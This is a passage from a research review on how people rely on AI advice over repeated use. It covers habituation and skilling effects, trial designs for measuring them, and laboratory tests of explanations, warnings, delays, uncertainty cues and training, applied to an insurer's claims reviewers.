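Raji and Liu illustrated the problem with data from a single-judge trial of pretrial risk scores. They divided the cases among two or three imaginary judges and used their models to recalculate the decisions. With two judges, the estimated effect was larger when one saw the score in every case and the other never did than when both saw it in half their cases. Changing who saw the score, and how often, changed the estimate by a factor of up to ten for non-white women but changed it little for white men.

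These results show how large the bias could be if judges behaved as the models assume, but they don't show that real judges behave that way. Raji and Liu used the original judge's actual decisions as the judges' default decisions, although the original judge made some of them after seeing the score. They describe the simulation as an illustration of the model and not a basis for statistical conclusions. A tenfold change can also be small in absolute terms if the original estimate was close to zero.

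The original trial's researchers tested for carry-over between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind they describe. It checked whether the order of the cases mattered, but a judge who sees the score in half of her cases soon settles at one level of responsiveness, whatever the order. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to vary how often different judges see the score.

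In their experiment on withheld advice, Wolczynski and colleagues similarly varied how often people received advice. The AI gave correct financial advice on either all eight tasks or only six. The exposure model predicts that people who receive advice less often will follow it less, but self-rated experts in the six-task group followed it more. This is only limited evidence against the model, because eight tasks is a short series and the researchers told the six-task group that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, which may have made the advice seem better considered.

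### Four effects of repeated use

If past cases affect later ones, "the effect of AI assistance" can refer to several quantities. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four. Y(past, now) is the average outcome on a given case, such as a reviewer's 500th claim. "Past" is 1 if she had the AI on all earlier claims and 0 if she never had it, and "now" is 1 if she has it on this claim and 0 if she doesn't. The assumed accuracies in the example are 75% for Y(0,0), 83% for Y(0,1), 72% for Y(1,1) and 70% for Y(1,0).

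| Effect | Formula | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | Always having the AI with never having it | −3 points |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Getting the AI for the first time with never having it | +8 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Being used to the AI with getting it for the first time | −11 points |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Losing the AI after long use with never having had it | −5 points |

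The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because Y(0,1) cancels out:

[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

In the example, 8 − 11 = −3. The AI helps reviewers who are new to it, but those who have used it for 500 claims do worse than if they had never had it. A trial that measured only reviewers' first use of the AI would support adopting a system that later lowers their accuracy.

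A change in the global effect over time can reflect both habituation and a change in the immediate effect. Suppose the AI raised accuracy by 10 points on the first claim, when no reviewer had used it before. By the 500th claim, the effect has fallen by 13 points, to −3. Habituation accounts for 11 of those points. The other two come from a fall in the immediate effect from 10 to 8, perhaps because reviewers without the AI have become better at the job and have less to gain from it.

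The signs of the effects can suggest what to fix. If the immediate effect is harmful but habituation is beneficial, people need time to learn the system, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice before they use it on live cases. If the AI helps at first and the benefit then shrinks, people may have started to accept everything or to ignore everything. The two effects on accuracy can't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. The insurer could also check whether its reviewers were accepting wrong verdicts more or less often than before.

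Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) assessed whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or carried over after people lost the assistance. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each.

The exact percentage is less certain than it looks. An AI tool did the search and screening, and one person checked the details it extracted, changing 36 of its entries on repeated exposure. The total also includes 21 trials that didn't randomise assistance but compared people before and after they received it. The trials compared assistance with no assistance, so the review doesn't show how often researchers track the effects of a warning or a delay over time.

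### Randomising cases, people or dates

Of the 274 trials, 52 randomised individual decisions. This design gives precise estimates because each person decides both with and without the AI, and so serves as their own comparison. It is also easy to run, since software can assign cases by something as simple as whether the case number is odd or even. But if earlier cases affect later decisions, the estimate of the global effect is generally biased, and adding more people does not reduce the bias.

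Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for several kinds of behaviour. If people agree with the AI more as they get used to it, then in a long trial:

bias = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

Here, p is the share of cases with AI output, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant past exposure raises the chance that a person agrees with the AI. With AI output on half the cases, 80% accuracy and a β of 20 percentage points, the bias is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or −6 points. If always having the AI would raise accuracy by 18 points, the trial's estimate will average 12 points.

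The bias is larger if experience helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose seeing the AI in every case makes people 20 points more likely to accept right outputs and 20 points less likely to accept wrong ones. People who see the AI in half of their cases get only half of that learning, so the bias is −(1 − p) × β, or −10 points.

Most of the trials (189) randomised people. In the simplest design, some people always have the AI and others never do. If the groups do not influence each other, the difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the global effect at any point in the trial. This estimate is less precise than one from comparing the same people with and without the AI, because people differ in ability. Later in the trial, the design cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, because nobody is getting the AI for the first time. It also cannot measure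 the skilling effect, because nobody loses the AI.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to estimate all four effects. An ordinary stepped wedge trial introduces a treatment to different groups on different dates, and theirs also withdraws it on different dates. In a six-month trial, the insurer would randomly assign some reviewers to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others would start in month 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and others would begin with the AI and lose it in one of those months. In month 4, the insurer could make four comparisons:

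- **Global effect:** reviewers who have had the AI since month 1, against those who have not yet had it
- **Immediate effect:** reviewers who are just starting, against those who have not yet had it
- **Habituation effect:** reviewers who have had it since month 1, against those who are just starting
- **Skilling effect:** reviewers who have just lost it, against those who have not yet had it

Wang and Baiocchi's model has one decision in each period, but the insurer's reviewers would handle hundreds of claims in their first month and might get used to the AI within days. The insurer should therefore estimate the immediate effect from the first few claims after each start date rather than the whole month.

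The double wedge loses precision because each comparison uses only some of the people. In month 4, for example, reviewers who started in month 2 belong to none of the groups above. Wang and Baiocchi simulated how many people the double wedge would need to estimate the average global effect with less total error (bias and random variation combined) than randomising decisions. When people increasingly agreed with the AI, it needed about 175 people if β was 20 points, 833 if β was 10 points and 3,678 if β was 5 points. When people instead lost confidence after seeing the AI make mistakes, it needed about 5,800 even with strong carry-over. These thresholds depend on the simulation's settings, but they suggest that in a trial of the median size, 89 people, randomising decisions would often estimate the global effect better despite some bias.

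| What researchers randomise | Bias if past cases matter | Precision | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Biased for the global effect, and gives no simple estimate of the other three | High | Low, since software assigns each case |
| People (always or never) | Unbiased for the global effect only | Lower, because people differ | Some staff go without for the whole trial |
| People's start and stop dates | Unbiased for all four effects | Lowest for the global effect | Many schedules to manage, and some staff lose a tool they are used to |

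Randomising people does not help if they influence one another. A reviewer who sees the warning may tell a colleague in the same office that the AI often misreads medical reports, and the colleague will start checking them too. The insurer could randomise whole offices instead, but it would need many of them, because differences between offices would limit precision no matter how many reviewers each had.

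### What happens when people lose the AI

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) randomised access to an AI system both during training and in a later test. In a 25-minute workshop, 336 medical trainees in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans using ten cases, and only some of them saw the AI's markings and predictions. The trainees then judged 30 new scans with or without the AI. The table gives their average accuracy on the new scans.

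| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The four groups correspond only roughly to Wang and Baiocchi's four outcomes, because the earlier exposure was a taught workshop rather than a period of ordinary use. The immediate effect is 7.7 points and habituation adds 5.8, for a global effect of 13.5. The skilling effect is 3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), so trainees who had learned with the AI did slightly better without it than those who had never seen it.

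Trainees who had seen the AI in the workshop rejected 15.5% of its correct outputs during the test, compared with 22.8% for the other trainees. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong outputs. This suggests that trainees who had seen the AI were better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and not just more willing to agree, but the AI was wrong on only five of the 30 scans.

The second experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use. Some of its 240 trainees had access to the AI for their first 15 scans and then worked without it. They diagnosed 87.7% of the remaining scans correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had access.

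Experiments disagree on whether using AI harms people's later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. Those who lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that earlier access to AI did no detectable harm to later unaided work, and that it raised the scores of less-educated participants by 0.171 standard deviations.

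He and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on which parts of the task people can skip. An assistant that supplies a complete solution lets people avoid the problem, while the trainees in their study still had the scan in front of them and could win money for accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in task, AI system and participants. Claims reviewers might learn from the AI if they read the file alongside its verdict, but might lose practice if they accept the verdict without opening the file.

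All of these experiments were short. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that their accuracy at judging news without AI fell by 15.3 points. That figure compares the same people on two dates, so it is not a skilling effect in Wang and Baiocchi's sense. The later items may have been harder, or people may have grown tired of the task. To isolate the effect of using AI, researchers would need a control group randomly assigned to spend the same four weeks without it.

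### Warnings, delays and feedback over time

The same definitions apply to an intervention if reviewers always have the AI and the insurer switches only the intervention on and off. The table gives invented effects on the number of wrong verdicts accepted per 20, six months after the start. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Intervention | Immediate | Habituation | Global | After removal (skilling) |
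|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | −4 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Forced delay | −3 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Audit feedback | 0 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

In a trial that measured only immediate effects, the warning would rank first and feedback last, but after six months the order is reversed. Feedback arrives after a decision, so it can improve only later decisions. Reviewers may keep what they have learned after the feedback stops.

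We know little about whether real interventions follow these patterns. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most research on AI-assisted decisions evaluates interventions within single sessions, so it can't show whether their effects persist. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who repeatedly see the same AI disclaimer may stop noticing it, as they do with banner advertisements. That is a reasonable hypothesis for the insurer's warning, but the paper does not measure how quickly people stop noticing.

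A forced delay may stay effective longer because reviewers cannot click past it, but they can learn to do other things while they wait, such as answering email. Using the delay less often might help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), pauses that appeared only when a person's trust was high reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The test lasted a single session, so it does not show whether people would get used to occasional pauses more slowly than to constant ones.

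There is better experimental evidence on feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback followed a consistently wrong AI no less than a consistently right one. They also randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback after each question. The AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the participant had given with high confidence. The table shows how often participants gave up that answer after discussing it with the AI.

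| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |

In an earlier experiment without feedback, people's willingness to follow the AI did not change systematically over the series, so they learned little about its reliability from repeated use alone. With feedback, the AI's past accuracy strongly affected whether people followed it, but this helped only those who had used the inaccurate AI. Feedback made people who had used the accurate AI more likely to abandon a correct answer. They had learned how often the AI was right, but this did not help them recognise the case where it was wrong.

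Five questions may be too few to learn more than that. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. Between the first ten and the last ten of 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when the display worked normally, and from 42% to 69% when it was reversed, so that high confidence signalled a likely error. Some of this gain may come from ordinary practice at the task. Even so, if the insurer's audits returned 20 claims a month to each reviewer, returning 50 would take two and a half months, and a four-week trial could miss most of the benefit.

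The follow-up has to match the period the insurer cares about. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing whether people can check claims without AI after practising with it, proposes a delayed test after 7 to 14 days but warns that a one-week test does not establish effects over months. It also treats repeated tests as part of what people experience, since taking one test may affect how they do on the next. The insurer can largely avoid this effect by auditing a random sample of each reviewer's ordinary claims every month and sharing the findings only with reviewers assigned to receive feedback.

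## What randomised laboratory trials of interventions found

The insurer cannot test every idea on its own staff for six months, so it needs laboratory evidence to choose which ones to test. The figures that matter are how often people accept wrong outputs, how often they accept right ones, and how accurate their final decisions are. Most laboratory trials last a single session, so they mainly measure immediate effects.

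### Explanations

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which included the law-school questions described earlier, explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Researchers once expected explanations to help people catch an AI's mistakes by letting them see its bad reasoning, but these experiments found no such benefit.

Later evidence mostly agrees with this. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish many of these experiments, so their conclusion draws on a partly separate body of work.

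The most detailed recent trial found that the format of an explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought).

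In the table, acceptance means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's, or the AI's first choice when it gave a list. Some acceptance rates are ranges because the researchers reported separate rates for right and wrong explanations.

| AI output | AI's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses accepted | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
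| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped physicians spot the AI's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten correct diagnoses, so the one extra correct case could have raised their accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on how often they would have solved that case despite wrong advice.

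The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. They first kept only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right under every format or wrong under every format, which made the comparison fair but left fewer cases. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They also fitted a regression to all the cases, adjusting for whether the AI was right. In that analysis, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.66 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. That estimate could still be biased if the cases that GPT-4 got wrong under one format were harder than those it got wrong under another.

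The acceptance rates provide little evidence that reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When shown reasoning, radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses, no less than when shown a diagnosis alone, though the 30% comes from only four cases. The ranked list seems to have done harm when its first choice was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists still tended to choose the first. Spitzer and colleagues also found that GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

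### Whether cheaper checking explains the conflicting results

Explanations might help only when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the AI's answer. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, because checking the AI's route took much less work than finding one. This benefit was smaller when the explanations were harder to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when the rewards for accuracy were larger.

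For the insurer, the idea implies that "denied because page 14 of the policy excludes flood damage" is a useful explanation, because a reviewer can check page 14 within a minute. "Denied because the claim resembles earlier fraud" gives her nothing to look up, so she must either trust it or work through the whole file. This fits the law-school results, since following an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question.

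The radiology trial is harder to reconcile with the theory. Step-by-step reasoning names findings that a radiologist can look for on the scan, so it should have lowered acceptance of wrong diagnoses, but it did not. Wrong explanations also did not make radiologists less likely to accept right diagnoses, which they accepted 94% of the time with a wrong explanation and 91% of the time with a right one. They may have recognised the right diagnoses without reading much of the reasoning, but in that case the reasoning was not what helped them.

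Easier checking could therefore plausibly explain the broad pattern. Experiments with mazes support this explanation well, but experiments on professional work offer little support. A direct test would give every reviewer the same explanation and randomise only whether it includes a link to the relevant page. If reviewers with the link accepted fewer wrong verdicts and just as many right ones, the likely reason would be that the link made checking easier.

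### Forced thought and the timing of advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called such designs "cognitive forcing functions". In their experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw its advice, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so staff who can choose their own settings might switch those designs off.

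Because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs, their main result does not show which design worked. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of advice separately in three preregistered experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was wrong on 7.5% of pairs. Each participant completed every condition, in blocks of 40 pairs.

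In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside the photographs in half of the blocks and had to press a key to see it in the other half. They pressed the key on 26.5% of pairs. Having to press the key made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant. Overall accuracy did not change detectably.

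People followed the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked about the pairs they were least sure of, on which they would have been more open to advice anyway, so the difference does not show that asking makes people more compliant.

The second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the AI's answer but gave a percentage rating of how similar the faces were only when participants asked for it. They asked on only 12.6% of pairs, and the arrangement did not improve accuracy. The cost-of-checking theory would predict this, because a single number gives people nothing to check against the photographs.

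In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs of photographs without AI, some with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and some under a conditional design. In the conditional design, they first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. However, their figures for the conditional design show the opposite pattern when every pair is counted.

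| | AI's answer always shown | Shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 94% | 96% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The paper reports lower overreliance under the conditional design because it counts only the pairs on which people saw the AI's answer. People who made the same mistake as the AI weren't shown its answer under that design, so their mistakes were left out, whereas the same mistakes were counted when the AI's answer always appeared.

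When the AI was wrong, participants' first answers already matched its answer on 26% of pairs. This rose to 38% after some participants who had been right saw that the AI disagreed and switched. Participants showed some judgement about when to switch, changing to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong.

Even so, the conditional design does not seem to have improved discrimination. D-prime was about 2.0 under that design and 2.1 when the AI's answer was always visible. People agreed with the AI more often overall, and since it was nearly always right, their accuracy rose slightly, though chance could explain the increase. The AI was wrong on only nine pairs in this experiment, so the result for wrong answers could easily differ with other photographs.

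An insurer that hides the AI's verdict until the reviewer has decided should therefore not assume that she will accept fewer of the AI's errors, even if she catches more of her own.

### Uncertainty cues and disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared plain advice from GPT-4o with three ways of showing people where an output is doubtful. They recruited 400 Americans online and assigned about 100 to each version. One group saw a disclaimer after every answer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw answers with the words where the model's uncertainty was highest highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

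Each participant answered two difficult five-option law-school questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right on about half of the law-school questions. The table covers the questions where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice on law-school questions | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | D-prime |
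|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 0.70 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 52% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 58% | 0.53 |

All three versions lowered acceptance of wrong advice. Highlighting lowered it by 18 percentage points, but also lowered acceptance of right advice by 14 points, although the 14-point drop could be due to chance. If an AI were right in 80 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would, at these rates, lead people to reject about 11 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones.

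None of the versions detectably changed final accuracy. Across all the groups, accuracy on the law-school questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if participants had always ended up with the right answer when either their first answer or the advice was right. The versions made no detectable difference partly because most first answers were wrong, so participants who rejected wrong advice often kept a different wrong answer. Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, although it doesn't lower accuracy.

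The disclaimer is the most promising result, because people who saw it accepted wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. Bo and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the two acceptance rates and report a p-value of 0.04. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their p-values appear to be one-sided, since two groups with the same score get a p-value of 0.5. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, as their preregistered plan allowed. With roughly 170 disagreements in each group, a difference in d-prime of 0.44 could easily be noise.

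The disclaimer did not clearly help participants tell helpful advice from harmful advice on the bean jars either. The bean-jar results depended on how far participants had to move towards the AI's estimate to count as relying on it. Leaving out the final number changed behaviour the most, apparently because many people preferred their own guess to doing the sum. If any movement towards the AI counts, leaving out the number cut acceptance of harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut acceptance of helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

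As with forced thought, participants did not enjoy the highlighting. It lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and usefulness, and of how confident the advice had made them feel. Their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones, so it would have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

### Warnings before the task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three preregistered experiments on a mock medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on samples with the same mix of cells.

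In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

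| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, participants who read about errors followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often. They did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right, so they had not simply become less willing to accept its advice. These results are consistent with participants being better able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

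The third experiment tested the same warning as the second. The warning lowered errors by only 3 points while the AI was on, with a 95% interval from about 9 points worse to 15 points better. The two results are compatible, given the chance variation in each. Pooling them gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. The warning probably helps, but by less than the second experiment alone suggests.

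In the third experiment, most of the harm remained despite the warning. People who never had the AI misclassified 4% of these samples, while people who had it without a warning misclassified 35%. The AI had added 31 percentage points of error, and the warning removed about a tenth of that.

Vicente and Matute make two further claims that their data support less well. They conclude that stressing the AI's error rate works better than stressing its accuracy, but the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was 7 points, which is well within chance. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's mistakes into later work without it, because unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, whereas warned participants did not. However, the direct difference between warned and unwarned participants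 was 9 points, which is of borderline significance even before correcting for multiple tests.

The task was also unusually easy to do without help. Participants who doubted the AI could ignore it and look carefully to see which colour was more common. Claims reviewers who doubt a verdict still have to work out whether it is wrong. The first experiment does show that knowing how often an AI errs is not enough to stop people following its mistakes. Participants who had received no information about accuracy gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, compared with a true rate of 17%), yet they followed its mistakes the most.

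Some notices aim only to make people use AI less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), American and Indian participants saw a chart of values attributed to an AI before writing short essays with its suggestions. In an experiment with 149 people, the AI wrote about 20% less of the final text when participants had seen the chart. This may be good for someone who wants more original essays, but the suggestions were neither right nor wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether people chose better among them. The warning labels for flattering chatbots discussed earlier likewise had a clearer effect on people's opinions of the AI than on what they took from it.

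### Interventions that respond to a person's trust

Constant explanations and warnings may tire people or make them too cautious, so software could offer them only when they seem necessary. *Adjust for Trust*, which also tested the occasional pauses described in the previous section, matched explanations to each person's current trust in the AI. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision. The AI's next answer came with reasons to believe it if the rating was below 5, and with reasons it might be wrong if the rating was above 8.

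Lay people, in groups of 30, answered two-option science questions, and doctors, in groups of 20, chose among four diagnoses. Each person made 30 decisions with a simulated AI that was wrong 29% of the time, or 36% in an overconfident version. They answered on their own before seeing the AI's advice and learned the right answer afterwards. In a further experiment, a real language model, Llama 3.1, helped two groups of 30 with the science questions.

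| Llama 3.1 experiment | No intervention | Explanations that depend on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The intervention reduced both kinds of mistake, an apparently unusually good result, but every row in the table depends on trust ratings, which the intervention could itself have affected. If a helpful explanation restores the trust of persuadable participants, they leave the low-trust group, while similar people who received no explanation stay in it.

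Comparing accuracy over all 30 decisions would avoid this problem. The researchers reported results for all disagreements between the person and the AI, and found improvements in nearly every setting, though smaller ones. They tested statistical significance only within the low-trust and high-trust moments, on the grounds that the AI behaved identically at other times. Including those other times would dilute an overall effect, but the comparison is still worth making because it keeps the randomisation.

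Participants who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so that they would read it. The 10-second pauses when trust was high worked without any explanation, so waiting may account for part of the explanations' apparent effect. When trust was low, telling people that "the AI is thinking" for 10 seconds did not help.

The insurer would also have difficulty measuring trust in practice. Reviewers will not rate their trust after every claim, and the best method tested for inferring trust from behaviour correlated with the ratings at only 0.51.

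### Training

Training is a natural choice for an employer that wants people to oversee AI, but it may have the least direct evidence of the interventions here. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

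Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The others received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by an average of about 28 points.

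The result shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after a substantial course, even when they are free to ignore it. Because every physician took the course, the trial can't tell us whether it helped. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a registration that appears to describe the same trial, also specified that everyone would be trained first. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, in which case the course may have halved the loss. They might equally have lost 14 or only 7, in which case the course may have had no effect or made the loss larger.

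As in the mammography study, neither group worked without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. The result is also based on only three planted errors.

To measure what training does, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the errors, which takes four groups. The effect of interest is the difference between two differences:

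protection from training = (score lost to errors without training) − (score lost to errors with training)

This needs a larger trial. If results varied as much as those of Qazi and colleagues, a trial with 88 physicians would estimate the protective effect with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Matching the original trial's margin of 5.7 points would take about 176 physicians.

Two experiments covered elsewhere in this report did randomise some form of training. In He and colleagues' experiment, medical trainees who had learned to read scans with an AI later accepted more of its correct outputs but rejected no more of its wrong ones. In the other, described in the next section, a short introduction to using AI did not stop it from misleading management consultants on one task. Neither experiment tested a long course in critical evaluation, but both give the insurer good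 reason to measure how many AI errors staff accept after training, not just whether they attended.

### Better discrimination or lower acceptance

Many of these trials used older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or simulated systems that erred far more often than an employer would tolerate. A general fall in acceptance does more harm when the AI is more accurate, so with better models it matters more whether an intervention helps people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result. "No clear change" means that the trial did not detect a difference, though in most cases a moderate one could still exist.

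| Intervention and comparison | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Final accuracy | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a diagnosis alone | About the same | Same or higher | +7.2 points | Partly a more accurate AI, with better discrimination unproven |
| Ranked list instead of a diagnosis alone | Much higher | About the same or lower | No clear change | Probably worse discrimination, though on partly different AI errors |
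| Advice on request instead of always, face matching | No clear change | Slightly lower | No clear change | Lower acceptance |
| Advice only after a disagreement instead of always, face matching | 38%, up from 28% | 96%, up from 94% | No clear change | Higher acceptance |
| Uncertainty highlighting, law-school questions | 38%, down from 56% | 52%, down from 66% | No clear change | Lower acceptance |
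| Answer left implicit, law-school questions | 37%, down from 56% | 58%, down from 66% | No clear change | Mostly lower acceptance |
| Disclaimer, law-school questions | 44%, down from 56% | 71%, up from 66% | No clear change | Possibly better discrimination, but not clearly repeated on the bean jars |
| General warning before classifying samples | About 9 points lower | No clear change | About +1.5 points over all samples | Better discrimination on a task that people could do alone |
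| Explanations that depend on trust | Lower when trust was high | Higher when trust was low | Higher at those moments | Unclear, because the intervention may have changed who was in each group |
| 20-hour course for physicians | Not tested against no course | Not tested against no course | Not tested against no course | Trained physicians remain vulnerable, and the effect of training is unknown |

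## Field experiments and natural experiments on reliance

Field studies show what people do with real cases, but they address three different questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

| Question | What differs between the groups | What the insurer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI output change decisions? | Whether reviewers see the AI's verdicts | What reviewers decided |
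| Do people catch its errors? | Whether the verdict is right or wrong, on otherwise similar claims | What they decided, and which verdicts were wrong |
| Does an added intervention change how people use it? | Whether reviewers who all see the verdicts also see the warning | What they decided, and which verdicts were wrong |

Most field studies address the first question. Few address the second, and the third has the least evidence of all.

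### Whether showing people AI output changes their decisions

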